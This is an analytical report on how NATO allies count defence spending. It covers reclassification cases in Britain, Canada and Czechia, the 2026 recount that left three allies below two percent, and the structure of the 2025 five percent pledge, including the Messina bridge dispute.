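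Most of the extra money did not go to payrolls, which makes the charge of waste less plausible. But equipment spending is still an input, so the figures don't show whether the money bought usable forces or left anyone better defended. A government that pays too much for a fighter jet raises its equipment share by more than one that gets a good price, and a jet counts in full even if it has no trained pilots or munitions.

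The 20 percent equipment guideline was also far more successful than the two percent guideline. Of the 20 allies below 20 percent in 2014, 12 had reached it by 2021, and all seven that were already above it stayed there. Only three of the 24 allies below two percent in 2014 had reached it by 2021. One likely reason is that a defence minister can raise the equipment share by moving money within the defence budget, or by spending most of any increase on equipment, whereas reaching two percent means taking money from other ministers or from taxpayers.

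## Pensions, police and coast guards counted as defence

A government can also raise its reported share without extra money or new activity, by counting as defence something it already pays for under another heading. The scope for this reclassification depends on NATO's definition, which covers pensions broadly and police narrowly, and leaves much to the judgement of the defence ministry that reports the spending.

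### What the definition covers

Under the text NATO updated in June 2026, a payment's purpose matters more than which ministry makes it. Spending on military forces counts as defence even if it comes from a budget outside the defence ministry.

Pensions count if the government pays them directly to retired soldiers or to retired civilian employees of military departments. There is a reasonable case for counting them, since a pension is part of what a soldier earns, and leaving it out would understate military spending in a country that paid low wages and good pensions. But this year's pension bill depends on how many people served decades ago, so a country that has halved its army keeps reporting part of the larger army's cost for a generation.

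Police forces and coast guards count only in proportion to the forces that meet four conditions:

- They have training in military tactics.
- They have the equipment of a military force.
- They can operate under direct military authority in deployed operations.
- They could realistically deploy outside the country in support of a military force.

NATO's conditions for counting police as defence matter most for countries with a gendarmerie, a police force with military status, such as Italy's Carabinieri. If a tenth of such a force meets the conditions, the defence ministry may report a tenth of the force's cost as defence spending. It may not include the cost of ordinary police work such as traffic patrols and burglary investigations.

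Peacekeeping and humanitarian operations count whichever ministry pays for them. The costs of research and of destroying weapons also count. Projects that serve both civilian and military users count only for their military part, and only if the government can identify or estimate that part. NATO's examples include airfields, weather services and navigation aids. A government that builds a runway for both airliners and fighter jets has to estimate how much of the cost is for the jets, and outsiders will find that estimate hard to check.

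The definition leaves out war damage payments, regional or local spending, and civil defence, which means measures to protect the population, such as shelters and warning systems. Counting military pensions but not air raid shelters is a little odd from a security point of view, since a shelter may save more lives.

### Permitted counting, widened reporting and ineligible claims

Politicians use the phrase "creative accounting" for several practices that deserve different verdicts.

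A government that has always counted its military pensions as defence spending is following NATO's rules, which let every ally do so. Greece probably exceeded two percent in 2014 only because it counted them. The 2025 edition of NATO's tables puts Greek defence spending for that year at 2.24 percent of GDP, about 420 million euros above the guideline. Personnel took 77 percent of the defence budget, a category that includes pensions, but the tables do not separate pensions from pay. If pensions took more than about a seventh of personnel spending, Greece would have missed the target without them.

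Widened reporting means that a government starts to count eligible items it left out in earlier years. This breaks no rule, and it may make the new figure easier to compare with other allies' figures. But the new figure is no longer comparable with the same country's figure for the year before.

A country breaks the rules if it counts spending that NATO's definition excludes. The Czech government's total for 2026 is a recent suspected case. It includes transport projects that experts did not expect NATO to recognise, according to Lidovky.cz's *Výdaje na obranu budou prioritou, vzkázal šéf NATO. Česku hrozí propad* (2026).

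### Britain's 2015 return

In 2015 Britain widened what it reported as defence spending. That July the chancellor, George Osborne, promised to spend two percent of national income on defence every year of the decade. Under its previous method, Britain was on course to miss the target in the first year.

*Shifting the goalposts?* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Defence Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, describes what changed. It uses calculations by Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, who worked out spending for the financial year 2015–16 under both methods. The last row of the table also subtracts about £1.5 billion of one-off money that Chalmers found in that year's budget, most of it unspent funds from 2012–13.

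| Method | Spending (million pounds) | Share of GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 39,019 | 2.08 |
| Earlier method | 36,820 | 1.97 |
| Earlier method, without one-off money | about 35,300 | about 1.89 |

Britain thus added about £2.2 billion to what it counted as defence spending. Chalmers lists war pensions (about £820 million), contributions to United Nations peacekeeping (about £400 million) and pensions for retired civilian staff of the defence ministry (perhaps £200 million). That leaves nearly £800 million, which was probably mostly income that the ministry generates itself, plus some spending on cyber security. Britain already counted the main pension scheme for retired soldiers, so this was not a new item.

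These figures imply a GDP of roughly £1,870 billion, so the two percent target was about £37.4 billion. Under the earlier method Britain would have been about £600 million short, a gap that war pensions alone were enough to close.

The House of Commons Defence Committee conceded in the text of its press notice, *2% Defence target achieved only through creative accounting, says Defence Committee* (2016), that the accounting was permissible, though the headline was harsher. The government rejected the charge of creative accounting altogether in its reply, which the committee published that June. Ministers argued that NATO sets the definition for all allies and that Britain should report everything the definition covers. Jonathan Parish, a senior NATO official, had already told the MPs that the changes were fully in line with the definition.

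The MPs had also asked the ministry to calculate the current share under its 2010 method. It refused, saying that figures based on outdated procedures would misrepresent current spending. This is unconvincing, because Chalmers had already done the calculation and printing the old series next to the new one would not mislead anyone.

The government had a better argument about GDP. Since 2010 statisticians had changed how they measured the British economy, which raised GDP by about 4 percent and made the target harder to reach. If Chalmers's GDP figure includes that whole change, undoing it would raise spending from 1.97 percent of GDP to about 2.05 percent, so Britain would narrowly have met the guideline with 2010 methods for both spending and GDP.

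Other figures in the reply make the wider count look worse. In 2010–11, when British troops were fighting in Afghanistan, Britain reported defence spending of £39,053 million, including £3,638 million for operations. In 2015–16 it reported £39,019 million, including £434 million for operations. The total hardly changed in cash terms, although spending on operations fell by £3.2 billion. The newly counted items made up for about two thirds of that fall.

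Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. The ministry said it had included the cost of operations since at least 2009 and thought it had done so before then. It could not verify this, because it keeps financial records for only seven years.

One critic, the defence analyst Julian Lindley-French, overstated the change when he told the committee that the government had added £5.7 billion, or 14 percent, to the defence budget. The addition in 2015–16 was 6 percent. Chalmers gives the same figures as Lindley-French, but as an estimate of what Britain might be adding by 2020, once it also counted spending on its intelligence agencies.

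Britain was also putting in some new money. Osborne had promised that the ministry's budget would grow by 0.5 percent a year after inflation, and Chalmers thought the alternative might have been another cut like the one in 2010, which was about 8 percent in real terms. In his view, this increase and a new security fund would pay for military capability, rather than the two percent promise.

Counting a new item as defence raises the reported share only once. With GDP expected to grow by 2.4 percent a year, Chalmers projected that Britain's share would fall to 1.85 percent by 2020–21 even under the new method. Counting the intelligence agencies' entire budget, about £2.2 billion, would have kept Britain at the two percent target only until 2018–19. Britain's share actually stayed between 2.08 and 2.10 percent from 2016 to 2019, according to NATO's tables, but they do not show how much of that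 came from counting further items.

The wider count's effect on the trend is clearer in an update by the House of Commons Defence Committee (2019). The defence ministry's own spending fell from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2010–11 to 1.8 percent in 2017–18, while spending under the NATO definition fell only from 2.5 to 2.1 percent. The change in method may not explain the whole difference, but anyone who followed only the NATO figure would have missed about a third of the decline.

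### Canada's Coast Guard

Canada has widened its reporting at least twice. In 2017 it began to count more spending by departments other than defence. By NATO's figures, its defence spending rose from 1.16 percent of GDP in 2016 to 1.44 percent in 2017, then fell to 1.30 percent in 2018. NATO does not break down the 2017 rise. The new categories should have raised the 2018 figure too, so they probably added no more than the 0.14 points that remained that year, and the rest of the rise looks like one-off spending.

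The jump is also why Canada made up so much of the 2017 increase in defence spending outside the United States, so part of the rise in Trump's first year may have come from a change in how spending was counted.

The second change came on 2 September 2025, when the government moved the Canadian Coast Guard from the fisheries department to the Department of National Defence. The department's news release, *National Defence Welcomes the Canadian Coast Guard to the Defence Team* (2025), mentions stronger maritime security and better coordination across government as reasons for the move.

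The move also changed the defence spending Canada reports to NATO. In 2023–24 Canada counted a little over 750 million Canadian dollars of the Coast Guard's budget as defence spending, according to the Department of National Defence's *Integration of the Canadian Coast Guard*, a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in December 2025. It would now count the whole budget, which Western Standard, a Canadian news site, puts at 2.4 billion dollars a year.

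NATO estimated Canada's 2025 defence spending at 62.7 billion Canadian dollars, or 2.01 percent of GDP, only about 260 million dollars above the two percent threshold. The table shows how the share changes with the amount of Coast Guard spending counted, assuming that the estimate includes the full Coast Guard budget.

| Coast Guard spending included | Total (million Canadian dollars) | Share of GDP (percent) |
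|---|---|---|
| All (2,400 million) | 62,713 | 2.01 |
| As in 2023–24 (750 million) | 61,063 | 1.96 |
| None | 60,313 | 1.93 |

The department argues that the share it counted would have grown anyway because of spending on new icebreakers and a broader security role. That is plausible, but the share would have had to reach almost 90 percent of the budget to keep Canada at two percent.

The Coast Guard matters much less for the overall rise in Canada's reported spending, which was due to grow by 18.4 billion dollars in 2025. The extra Coast Guard money comes to about 1.7 billion, or 9 percent of that growth. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced in March that the country had reached two percent by spending more than 63 billion dollars across more than a dozen departments and agencies.

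The NATO definition probably does not allow Canada to count the whole Coast Guard. The conditions for coast guards concern training, equipment, command and deployment abroad, and moving the fleet to another minister does not by itself change any of these. The department's briefing describes the Coast Guard as civilian and unarmed, with no plans to arm it, and says it will not take on a defence role. Nearly half of its 126 vessels are search and rescue lifeboats. Some of its work, such as maintaining 17,000 buoys and other navigation aids, could count under the rule on mixed projects, but that rule covers only the military part.

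The government had also proposed a law that would let the Coast Guard carry out security patrols and share the information it collects with the armed forces. The law might make more of the Coast Guard's budget eligible, but parliament had not passed it by the time of the briefing. Under the wording of the definition, counting the entire budget looks harder to justify than counting Britain's war pensions did.

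The loudest critic has been James Bezan, the opposition Conservatives' defence spokesman. Western Standard quotes him as saying that the Coast Guard had never counted towards defence, which the figure for 2023–24 contradicts. He made a stronger argument in The Hill Times' *Enlisting Coast Guard to buoy defence spending expected to hit choppy waters*, where he said that the ships might need weapons and military personnel on board for the spending to count in full. CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that by March 2026 he was also objecting to counting veterans' pensions. This objection is weaker because the definition expressly includes pensions for retired soldiers.

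Outsiders cannot check the whole Canadian total because it includes spending by bodies that the department says it cannot disclose. The department does name several others whose spending counts, including Veterans Affairs and the foreign ministry.

### Comparing countries and comparing years

The governments' best argument for counting these items is consistency between allies. If one country reports its war pensions and another leaves them out, the second appears to spend less by comparison than it really does. British MPs acknowledged a precedent even for counting intelligence agencies, since an estimated 90 percent of US national intelligence spending goes through the Pentagon's budget. A country that has only recently started counting such items is hardly more at fault than one that has always done so.

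The critics are comparing a country's spending with its own past spending, and the new method distorts that comparison. Statistical offices face the same problem when they change how they measure GDP, and they usually recalculate earlier years. Britain could have done this, or published totals under both methods for a few years. The main drawback would have been the embarrassment of reporting 1.97 percent just after promising 2 percent.

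The timing also gives grounds for suspicion. Britain in 2015 and Canada in 2025 both began counting more items as defence in a year when their earlier method would probably have left them just short of two percent. A government far above or below the target has less reason to search other ministries' budgets for eligible items, although Canada did so in 2017, when its spending was well under two percent. Chalmers warned that Britain's readiness to change its counting rules could undermine the target's credibility.

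Critics also object that the additions buy no military capability. This is true of the pensions, and of most of what the Coast Guard was already doing, such as breaking ice and rescuing sailors. At Wales the allies linked the spending increases to their Capability Targets, and £820 million of war pensions does nothing to meet those. A minister might reply that two percent measures how much of a burden a country carries, and that pensions are part of the burden, but that would be a fair answer only if the allies had promised nothing more than to share the burden.

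## From the 2022 invasion to the 2026 recount

Reclassification made the most difference while defence budgets were growing slowly. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, governments began adding new money much faster. CSIS calculates that the European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33 percent after inflation between 2014 and 2022, and by an estimated 54 percent between 2022 and 2025.

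The 54 percent figure slightly overstates the growth because the 2022 total leaves out Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO in 2023 and 2024, while the 2025 total includes them. With both countries counted in both years, growth is about 48 percent. That is still 14 percent a year, compared with less than 4 percent a year before the invasion.

Spending by the European allies and Canada rose slowly at first, growing by only 3.8 percent in 2022, according to tables NATO published in August 2025. Eight of these allies raised their budgets in cash terms that year but spent less than in 2021 after inflation. Norway's budget, for example, grew by 15 percent in kroner but shrank by 10 percent in real terms. Seven allies reached two percent of GDP in 2022.

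For the same countries, annual growth in defence spending then rose to about 8 percent in 2023, 15 or 16 percent in 2024 and nearly 20 percent in 2025. The 2025 increase, which NATO puts at more than 90 billion dollars in 2021 prices, was about as large as those of the previous two years combined.

### The Vilnius commitment and the 2024 count

At a summit in Vilnius in July 2023, NATO's leaders replaced the cautious wording of 2014 with "an enduring commitment" to invest at least two percent of GDP every year, and added that many of them would need to spend more. That year, 20 of the 30 members with armed forces were still spending less than two percent.

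A year later, at the Washington summit, the leaders declared that "more than two-thirds of Allies have fulfilled their commitment" (NATO). They relied on June 2024 estimates that put 23 of the 32 allies at two percent or more. The August 2025 tables show only 18 for 2024, or 56 percent. Albania, Bulgaria, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia fell short, with shares between 1.70 and 1.96 percent. The leaders had counted planned spending as a fulfilled commitment with almost half the year left.

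### War, Washington and the deadline

Governments had several reasons to spend more after 2022. Russia was fighting a war on NATO's border, the ten-year deadline they had set at the 2014 Wales summit was approaching, and American complaints grew louder after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Where and when spending rose helps to separate the effects of these causes.

The war is the best explanation for the rise in spending up to 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the six allies that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Poland) raised their combined spending by 63 percent in real terms, while the other European allies and Canada raised theirs by 21 percent. Trump was out of office throughout. Poland went from 2.21 to 3.79 percent of GDP, which a government that only wanted to meet the two percent pledge would have had no reason to do.

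The Wales deadline probably mattered to some governments. Germany and the Netherlands both reached exactly 2.00 percent in 2024, the deadline year, which suggests they set their budgets to just meet the target. But several allies were still far below two percent when the deadline passed, and then made most of the increase in a single year. The table shows seven of them, using the August 2025 estimates.

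| Ally | Share of GDP, 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Real growth in 2025 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.16 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 57 |
| Canada | 1.20 | 1.47 | 2.01 | 39 |
| Italy | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.01 | 35 |
| Luxembourg | 0.56 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 69 |
| Portugal | 1.39 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 29 |
| Slovenia | 1.30 | 1.37 | 2.02 | 51 |
| Spain | 1.14 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 43 |

Fear of Russia does not explain this pattern well. The war was three years old by 2025, and Italy had spent the same share of GDP in 2024 as in 2022. Seven governments would also be unlikely to arrive at the same figure if each had assessed the danger for itself. In all, 12 allies expected to spend between 2.00 and 2.03 percent of GDP in 2025.

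American pressure is a better explanation. Nieuws.nl's *Minstens drie NAVO-landen staken toch te weinig in defensie* (2026) reports that before the leaders met in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, pressed hard for the countries still below two percent to reach it, because otherwise they and NATO as a whole risked Trump's anger. Antena 3's *Toate statele NATO ating pragul de 2% din PIB pentru apărare* reports that Rutte later credited the US administration with the rise in spending. He had diplomatic reasons to flatter Trump, but the clustering at two percent suggests he was largely right about the countries in the table.

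A government that aims for exactly two percent also has no margin if a ministry underspends its budget or NATO refuses to count some of the reported spending, as three governments found out in 2026.

### How 31 allies became 28

Ford (2025) reported the August figures under the headline *NATO members all hit 2% target, but only 3 meet new goal*, although the article said that all members were set to reach 2 percent, not that they had. The tables used information up to 3 June 2025, when nearly seven months of the year remained. They put Czechia at 2.00 percent, Albania at 2.01 and Slovenia at 2.02.

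Doubts about Czechia's defence spending surfaced in December. Petr Fiala, whose government had just left office, said the country had spent 171.7 billion crowns, or 2.02 percent of GDP. His successor as prime minister, Andrej Babiš, said Rutte and the American ambassador were worried that Czechia was missing the target. In January a source at NATO headquarters told the business daily e15 that Czechia had for several years been reporting items that were hard to accept as defence. e15's *Česko to nezvládne a NATO se bude zlobit* forecast that the final share would fall to between 1.8 and 1.9 percent.

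Even so, in March 2026 the foreword to NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026) said that all allies had "reported" figures at or above two percent. That was accurate, since reporting a figure is different from having it accepted. The report listed Czechia at 2.01 percent, marked with an "e" for estimated. According to the German broadcaster DW, ten allies, including all three that later fell short, had filed figures between 2.00 and 2.05 percent. Much of the press missed the distinction and reported that every ally had met the target.

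On 26 April Babiš told the Czech public that NATO had recognised only 1.85 percent for 2025. Fiala replied by citing the 2.01 percent figure in the annual report. On 17 June Rutte confirmed at a press conference in Brussels that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania had all missed the target. On 7 July, the first day of the Ankara summit, NATO published the revised figures.

| Ally | 2025 share as expected in August 2025 | 2025 share as published in July 2026 | Estimate for 2026 |
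|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| Slovenia | 2.02 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| Albania | 2.01 | 1.48 | above 2 |

The recount left 28 allies above two percent in 2025, four times as many as in 2022. At 2021 prices, the three shortfalls total less than a billion dollars, out of more than 571 billion spent by the European allies and Canada, so the recount barely changes how fast spending has grown since the invasion. But it undermines the claim, which NATO had been able to make for about three months, that every ally had kept the promise.

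Some publications also repeated the old claim after the correction. On 1 July, two weeks after Rutte's announcement, Anadolu Agency's *NATO defense spending* still reported that all 32 members had met the threshold in 2025, and CSIS used the uncorrected count in its briefing for the summit.

### What NATO struck out of the Czech return

Fiala's figure of 171.7 billion crowns included money from several ministries, with 154.4 billion coming from the defence ministry. The table compares both amounts with what NATO accepted, using the GDP implied by Fiala's figures.

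| | Billion crowns | Share of GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Total claimed by Fiala | 171.7 | 2.02 |
| Defence ministry's own money | 154.4 | 1.82 |
| Total accepted by NATO | about 158 | 1.86 |

NATO's total is thus close to the defence ministry's money alone, so most of the 17 billion crowns from elsewhere must have dropped out of the total. The largest known part of that money was for transport. In the autumn of 2025 the Fiala government decided to count as defence spending more than 8 billion crowns from the transport ministry, for a railway junction at Česká Třebová, a stretch of the D11 motorway towards Poland and a motorway section near Kaplice. e15's *Bude NATO jezdit vlakem na Karlštejn?* quotes the then transport minister, Martin Kupka, who argued that NATO regards Czechia as a transit country and that the projects were strategic. He also said that reclassifying the spending would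 not affect the budget balance, because it was really a "recolouring".

Other items came from the interior ministry, the National Security Authority and the state material reserves. Only some of this money serves the armed forces. The food and fuel reserves, for instance, are also for civilian emergencies.

Centrum.cz's *Česko vykázalo v obraně rekordní sumu na infrastrukturu. NATO většinu neuznalo*, an article by the investigative site HlídacíPes.org, found that infrastructure made up 14.07 percent of expected Czech defence spending, or 23.6 billion crowns, in the August 2025 edition of NATO's tables by category. In the revised figures it made up 5.74 percent, which works out at about 9 billion. The difference of about 14 billion roughly equals the gap between what Fiala claimed and what NATO accepted.

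The gap is also much larger than the 8 billion crowns of transport projects. Either NATO rejected other building work, or the government did not carry out everything it had planned. In December the Czech president, Petr Pavel, had predicted that the country would miss the target because of rising GDP and the defence ministry's limited ability to spend its money. He did not mention roads. Some of the gap may therefore be unspent money, though the accounts from both governments concentrate on what NATO disallowed.

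Little of the transport money could count because of the rule on mixed projects. Jan Pavel, an economist who sat on the National Budget Council, the country's fiscal watchdog, gave the example of a bridge designed to carry 40 tonnes. If the army needs it to carry 60 tonnes for its tanks, the government may count only the extra cost of the stronger bridge.

### Slovenia and Albania

Much less is known about the other two countries, Slovenia and Albania, although their shortfalls were far larger than the Czech Republic's 7 percent. Slovenia planned to spend 1,405 million euros in 2025. If its GDP came out as expected, a share of 1.57 percent means NATO accepted about 1,090 million, or 22 percent less. The same calculation for Albania gives about 40 billion leks against a planned 54 billion, a shortfall of 26 percent.

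A senior NATO official, quoted anonymously by Nieuws.nl, said that a check of the books had found that the three countries fell short, and that they had, for example, counted spending that does not qualify. He did not say how far this applied to each country. The revised figures also use actual spending, while the earlier ones used plans, so delayed purchases could explain part or all of a country's gap. That seems plausible for Albania, which had planned to raise its spending by 23 percent in real terms in one year. Based on the published shares of GDP, it may have spent less in 2025 than in 2024. Slovenia's spending did rise, but by about 18 percent instead of the planned 51.

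### Had the method changed?

Both Czech governments say that NATO's approach changed, but they draw different conclusions. The allies had agreed in The Hague on a new target with two categories, one for core defence and a broader one that can include infrastructure. Jana Černochová, Fiala's defence minister, argues that NATO applied these new rules to 2025 retroactively, and that Czechia had met its commitment in 2024 and 2025 under the old rules. She compared it to buying a car in 1990 and having it judged by the standards of 2020. In Respekt's *Naše vláda věřila, že dvouprocentní závazek na obranu splnila* (2026), she said she had warned colleagues that NATO might reject some items from other ministries, but was surprised that it accepted none.

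Černochová also said that her government had followed the advice of its ambassador to NATO, Jakub Landovský, who held that the more items the government could find in other ministries, the better. Landovský is now the Babiš government's commissioner for meeting the country's NATO commitments.

Babiš says that Fiala's government never met the target and lied about it. His defence minister, Jaromír Zůna, is milder. In ČT24's *NATO Česku neuzná jako obranné výdaje asi dvacet miliard, řekl ČT Zůna*, he said that NATO had assessed for the first time which items were eligible, and that including the transport projects had not been a mistake, because the decision followed from the conclusions reached in The Hague. He had good reason to be milder, since his own government was counting 19.6 billion crowns of transport projects for 2026, more than twice as much as its predecessor. These included a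 road junction near Brno and the railway line from Beroun to Karlštejn. When Babiš's party was in opposition, one of its leading members had called counting the Kaplice motorway as defence spending a phantasmagoria.

The claim that the rules themselves changed is weak. The leaders in The Hague tied core defence spending to the definition they had already agreed, so a civilian motorway was no more eligible before the summit than after it. NATO's doubts about Czech returns also went back several years. NATO does seem to have applied the definition more strictly, which is a fairer complaint. A government whose returns pass without objection year after year will reasonably assume that they are acceptable. The NATO source who spoke to e15 in January said that money for security agencies and reserves could count only in the broader category "this year", meaning 2026. That gives some support to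 Černochová's view that 2025 should have been treated more leniently. Zbyněk Dubský, an academic at the Prague University of Economics and Business, called the change a development of the approach and not a complete change of method.

Černochová's case is weakest on transport. Josef Flek, who chairs the parliamentary defence committee and whose party belonged to the Fiala government, says he heard from the army that counting such items as defence spending was not a good approach. He also thinks there were signs that Czechia missed the target in 2024, although the August 2025 tables still put its spending that year at 2.08 percent. If it did, the count of 18 allies meeting the target in 2024 is also too high.

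### Who could check, and how late

As Zůna described the procedure, each ally submits a national report, which in the Czech case is about 600 pages long. NATO's staff and planners assess it and write a paper for representatives of all the allies, who then discuss the country at a joint meeting. The meeting on Czechia took place in Brussels in the third week of April 2026. The annual report had come out a month earlier, so its figure for Czechia had not yet gone through this review.

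People with access to the accounts do therefore check the spending carefully, but the result comes late. The public learned it nearly four months after the end of the year in question, and officially after almost six. By then Fiala's government, which had filed the estimate, had left office. Its successor had every reason to publicise the finding, and Babiš gave the public a number before NATO did. If Fiala had stayed in office, Czech voters might have had to wait until the summer.

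Outsiders can compare the totals and the shares for equipment, personnel, infrastructure and other costs, as HlídacíPes.org did, but unlike NATO's reviewers, they cannot see which items NATO rejected. When the site asked, a NATO spokesperson declined to comment and said this was for the Czech side to explain. The site has asked the defence ministry for a list of the rejected projects.

Domestic bodies had the advantage of seeing the budget before anyone spent the money. The National Budget Council objected to the transport items in the 2026 budget long before NATO's review, and President Pavel said in March that most of the items were plainly ineligible, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Pavel*. Neither could stop the government from reporting those items as defence spending. Czech law requires defence spending of at least two percent of GDP, and Babiš's party had voted for it. The law gave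 the council and the president a standard to hold the government to, but it may also have made the accounting worse, since a government short of money can comply by classifying railway spending as defence.

### What followed for the three allies

None of the three faced a formal penalty. When Rutte confirmed the shortfalls, he said the three had clearly committed to exceed two percent in 2026 and praised the Czech government for working hard on it (ČT24). Two days later, Babiš announced that Czechia would miss the target again, saying his government first had to put the public finances in order (HN24, *Česko ani tento rok nesplní záväzok dvoch percent na obranu, vyhlásil Babiš*, 2026). After the Ankara summit, he was pleased to have escaped criticism there (e15, *NATO chtělo víc, tak Babiš nasliboval miliardy*). Trump complained at the summit about allies' contributions, as well as about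 Iran and Greenland (Janes, *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist*, 2026).

Slovenia is the only ally that NATO expects to fall short of two percent in 2026. Its new government also plans to reach the target, according to a note in the July figures reported in iDNES.cz's *Česko letos splní dvouprocentní cíl výdajů na obranu, ukazují odhady NATO*. Albania, which will host the next summit, should exceed two percent, though it would have to raise its defence spending as a share of GDP by more than a third from 2025.

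Novinky's *Pět členů NATO dá letos na obranu podle odhadů přes 3,5 procenta* (2026) reports that NATO's July estimate of Czech defence spending for 2026 is 2.01 percent of GDP. The annual report gave the same figure for 2025 before the review reduced it. In April, NATO's planners had put the 2026 share at 1.78 percent, and the defence ministry's budget alone comes to 1.73 percent. Infrastructure makes up 7.91 percent of the new estimate, and the government still wants spending on motorways and railways to count. NATO is expected to publish the checked result around the middle of 2027.

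## The five percent pledge of 2025 and its broader category

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO leaders replaced the two percent target with a promise to spend five percent of GDP by 2035. NATO later found that three allies had missed two percent in 2025. Up to 1.5 points of the five percent can go on things outside NATO's definition of defence spending, including some kinds of spending that NATO later refused to accept from Czechia.

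### How five percent became 3.5 plus 1.5

The five percent figure came from Donald Trump, who pressed allies to go from two percent to five after he returned to the White House, according to Mediafax's *Estimări NATO* (2026). In 2018 he had proposed four percent. The European allies and Canada together spent about 2.3 percent in 2025, so five percent under the existing definition would have required them to more than double their defence budgets.

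Mark Rutte responded by dividing the five percent figure. In *NATO summit in The Hague*, a commentary for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, Szymański describes the result as a compromise between American pressure, what European governments could afford, and the needs of NATO's defence planning. The two percent figure, by contrast, came from the median of past spending. Defence ministers had agreed new Capability Targets about three weeks before the summit. According to leaks cited by Szymański, the targets increased required capabilities by 30 percent on average and ground-based air defence fivefold. The targets are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether meeting them would cost 3.5 percent of GDP.

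Governments also haggled over the deadline. The Baltic states wanted 2030 and Rutte first proposed 2032, but most allies preferred 2035, pointing out that they had also had ten years to reach two percent. Governments argued until the last moment about what the extra 1.5 percent could include.

Szymański thinks the structure made the pledge easier to accept. Governments could spread the core increase over a decade, well beyond their current terms, and meet the rest with investments outside their defence ministries. Techau had criticised the Wales pledge for having a similarly long deadline.

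### What the declaration says

The declaration is 422 words long by Anderson and MacDonald's count, compared with about 13,000 in the Wales declaration. In the text NATO published, allies "commit to invest 5% of GDP annually" by 2035 and divide that sum into two categories.

| Feature | Wales, 2014 | The Hague, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Allies below 2 percent "aim to move towards" it | Allies "commit to invest" 5 percent |
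| What counts | The NATO definition | At least 3.5 percent under the NATO definition, up to 1.5 percent on broader spending |
| Deadline | Within a decade | 2035 |
| National plans | None until leaders added them in 2017 | Annual plans for reaching 3.5 percent |
| Review | Every year | Trajectory and balance of spending in 2029 |
| Equipment | 20 percent of defence spending | No new target |
| Penalty | None | None |

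The core promise is much firmer than the one made at Wales. A country that raised its spending from 2.0 to 2.2 percent by 2035 would keep a promise to "move towards" 3.5 percent but break the 2025 pledge.

The wording for the broader category is looser. Allies "will allocate" at least 3.5 percent to core defence but "will account for" up to 1.5 percent for the broader category. A government can account for money it was already spending, without setting aside any more.

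"At least" and "up to" also do different jobs. If the 1.5 percent is a ceiling on what an ally may count, the sum works like this:

counted total = core spending + the smaller of (broader spending, 1.5)

An ally keeps the pledge if its core spending is at least 3.5 percent of GDP and its counted total is at least 5 percent. A country spending 2 percent on core defence and 3 percent on broader security would be credited with only 3.5 percent in total, because the broader category counts for at most 1.5 percent. It could not reach the target by spending more on motorways. A country that spent 4 percent on core defence and 1 percent on the broader category would pass. The text is unclear about a country that spends 3.5 percent on core defence and 0.5 percent on the broader category. That country meets both limits in paragraph 3, since 0.5 is within "up to 1.5", but its total is one percentage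 point short of the five percent in paragraph 2.

The annual plans must show a "credible, incremental path". This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of the last decade, when many allies left most of the increase to the final years. Szymański describes the plans as covering the full five percent. But in the pledge, the sentence about plans comes directly after the 3.5 percent promise and refers to "this goal", so the broader category seems to need no plan.

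The 2029 review will consider the pace of increases and the balance between the two categories. Allies could use it to tighten the broader category, or to lower the total after Trump, who demanded it, leaves office in January of that year.

### What the broader category admits

The declaration lists five purposes: protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, ensuring civil preparedness and resilience, unleashing innovation, and strengthening the defence industry. It introduces them with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so the list is not complete.

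Some of this spending fills gaps in the NATO definition, which leaves out civil defence. Ports, railways and bridges that can take heavy military traffic also matter, because reinforcements have to cross Europe to reach the eastern border.

Almost any infrastructure project has some possible military use. NATO's definition of core spending includes only the military part of a mixed project, but the declaration sets no such limit on the broader category and does not list eligible items. Each government therefore decides what to report, and the other allies can object afterwards.

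### The Messina bridge

Italy's plan for a bridge between Sicily and the mainland, a very old idea, became the first public test. The current design's 3.3-kilometre main span would be the longest of any suspension bridge. In April 2025, two months before the summit, a government document said the bridge would help Italian and allied forces move around, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Strait Bridge, US*. Sicily hosts several important military bases. When the government approved the project in August, it presented the bridge as a possible corridor for sending troops to NATO's southern flank (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

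Kington (2025), in *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending*, reports that the bridge had a budget of 13.5 billion euros, while the broader category, at 1.5 percent of GDP, came to about 30 billion a year for Italy. Equita, an Italian investment bank, called counting the bridge "opportunistic accounting". It estimated that construction would cost around 4 billion euros a year at its peak, or 0.2 percent of GDP. The bridge could thus have filled about an eighth of the category in those years.

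The US ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, objected in a Bloomberg interview on 2 September, saying the target was not about "bridges that have no strategic military value" or schools with an imaginary military purpose. He also said that NATO now had monitoring mechanisms, which it had lacked after the Wales summit.

Italy's transport ministry replied that the state had already financed the whole bridge, that it had earmarked no defence funds for it, and that using "NATO resources" was not currently on the agenda. Kington took this as a promise not to count the bridge as security-related spending, but the words he quotes don't rule that out. Nobody had suggested that NATO would pay, and Italy can report its own civilian spending as security-related without drawing on a defence budget.

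Italy's Court of Auditors then rejected the project in October 2025, forcing the government to restart the approval process, as QuiFinanza's *Il Ponte sullo stretto costerà 10 miliardi* reports. Parliament later approved a decree that put the total cost at 14.4 billion euros and moved about 2.8 billion of spending from 2026–2029 to 2030–2034, according to Philenews' *Πράσινο φως για τη γέφυρα-μαμούθ της Μεσογείου*. On 7 October 2026, Calabrò (2026), in *Ponte sullo Stretto, dopo gli OK di UE e IROPI*, still expected the first building sites to open by the end of the year. However, her outlet, the local news site StrettoWeb, is openly enthusiastic about the bridge, and earlier start dates have slipped.

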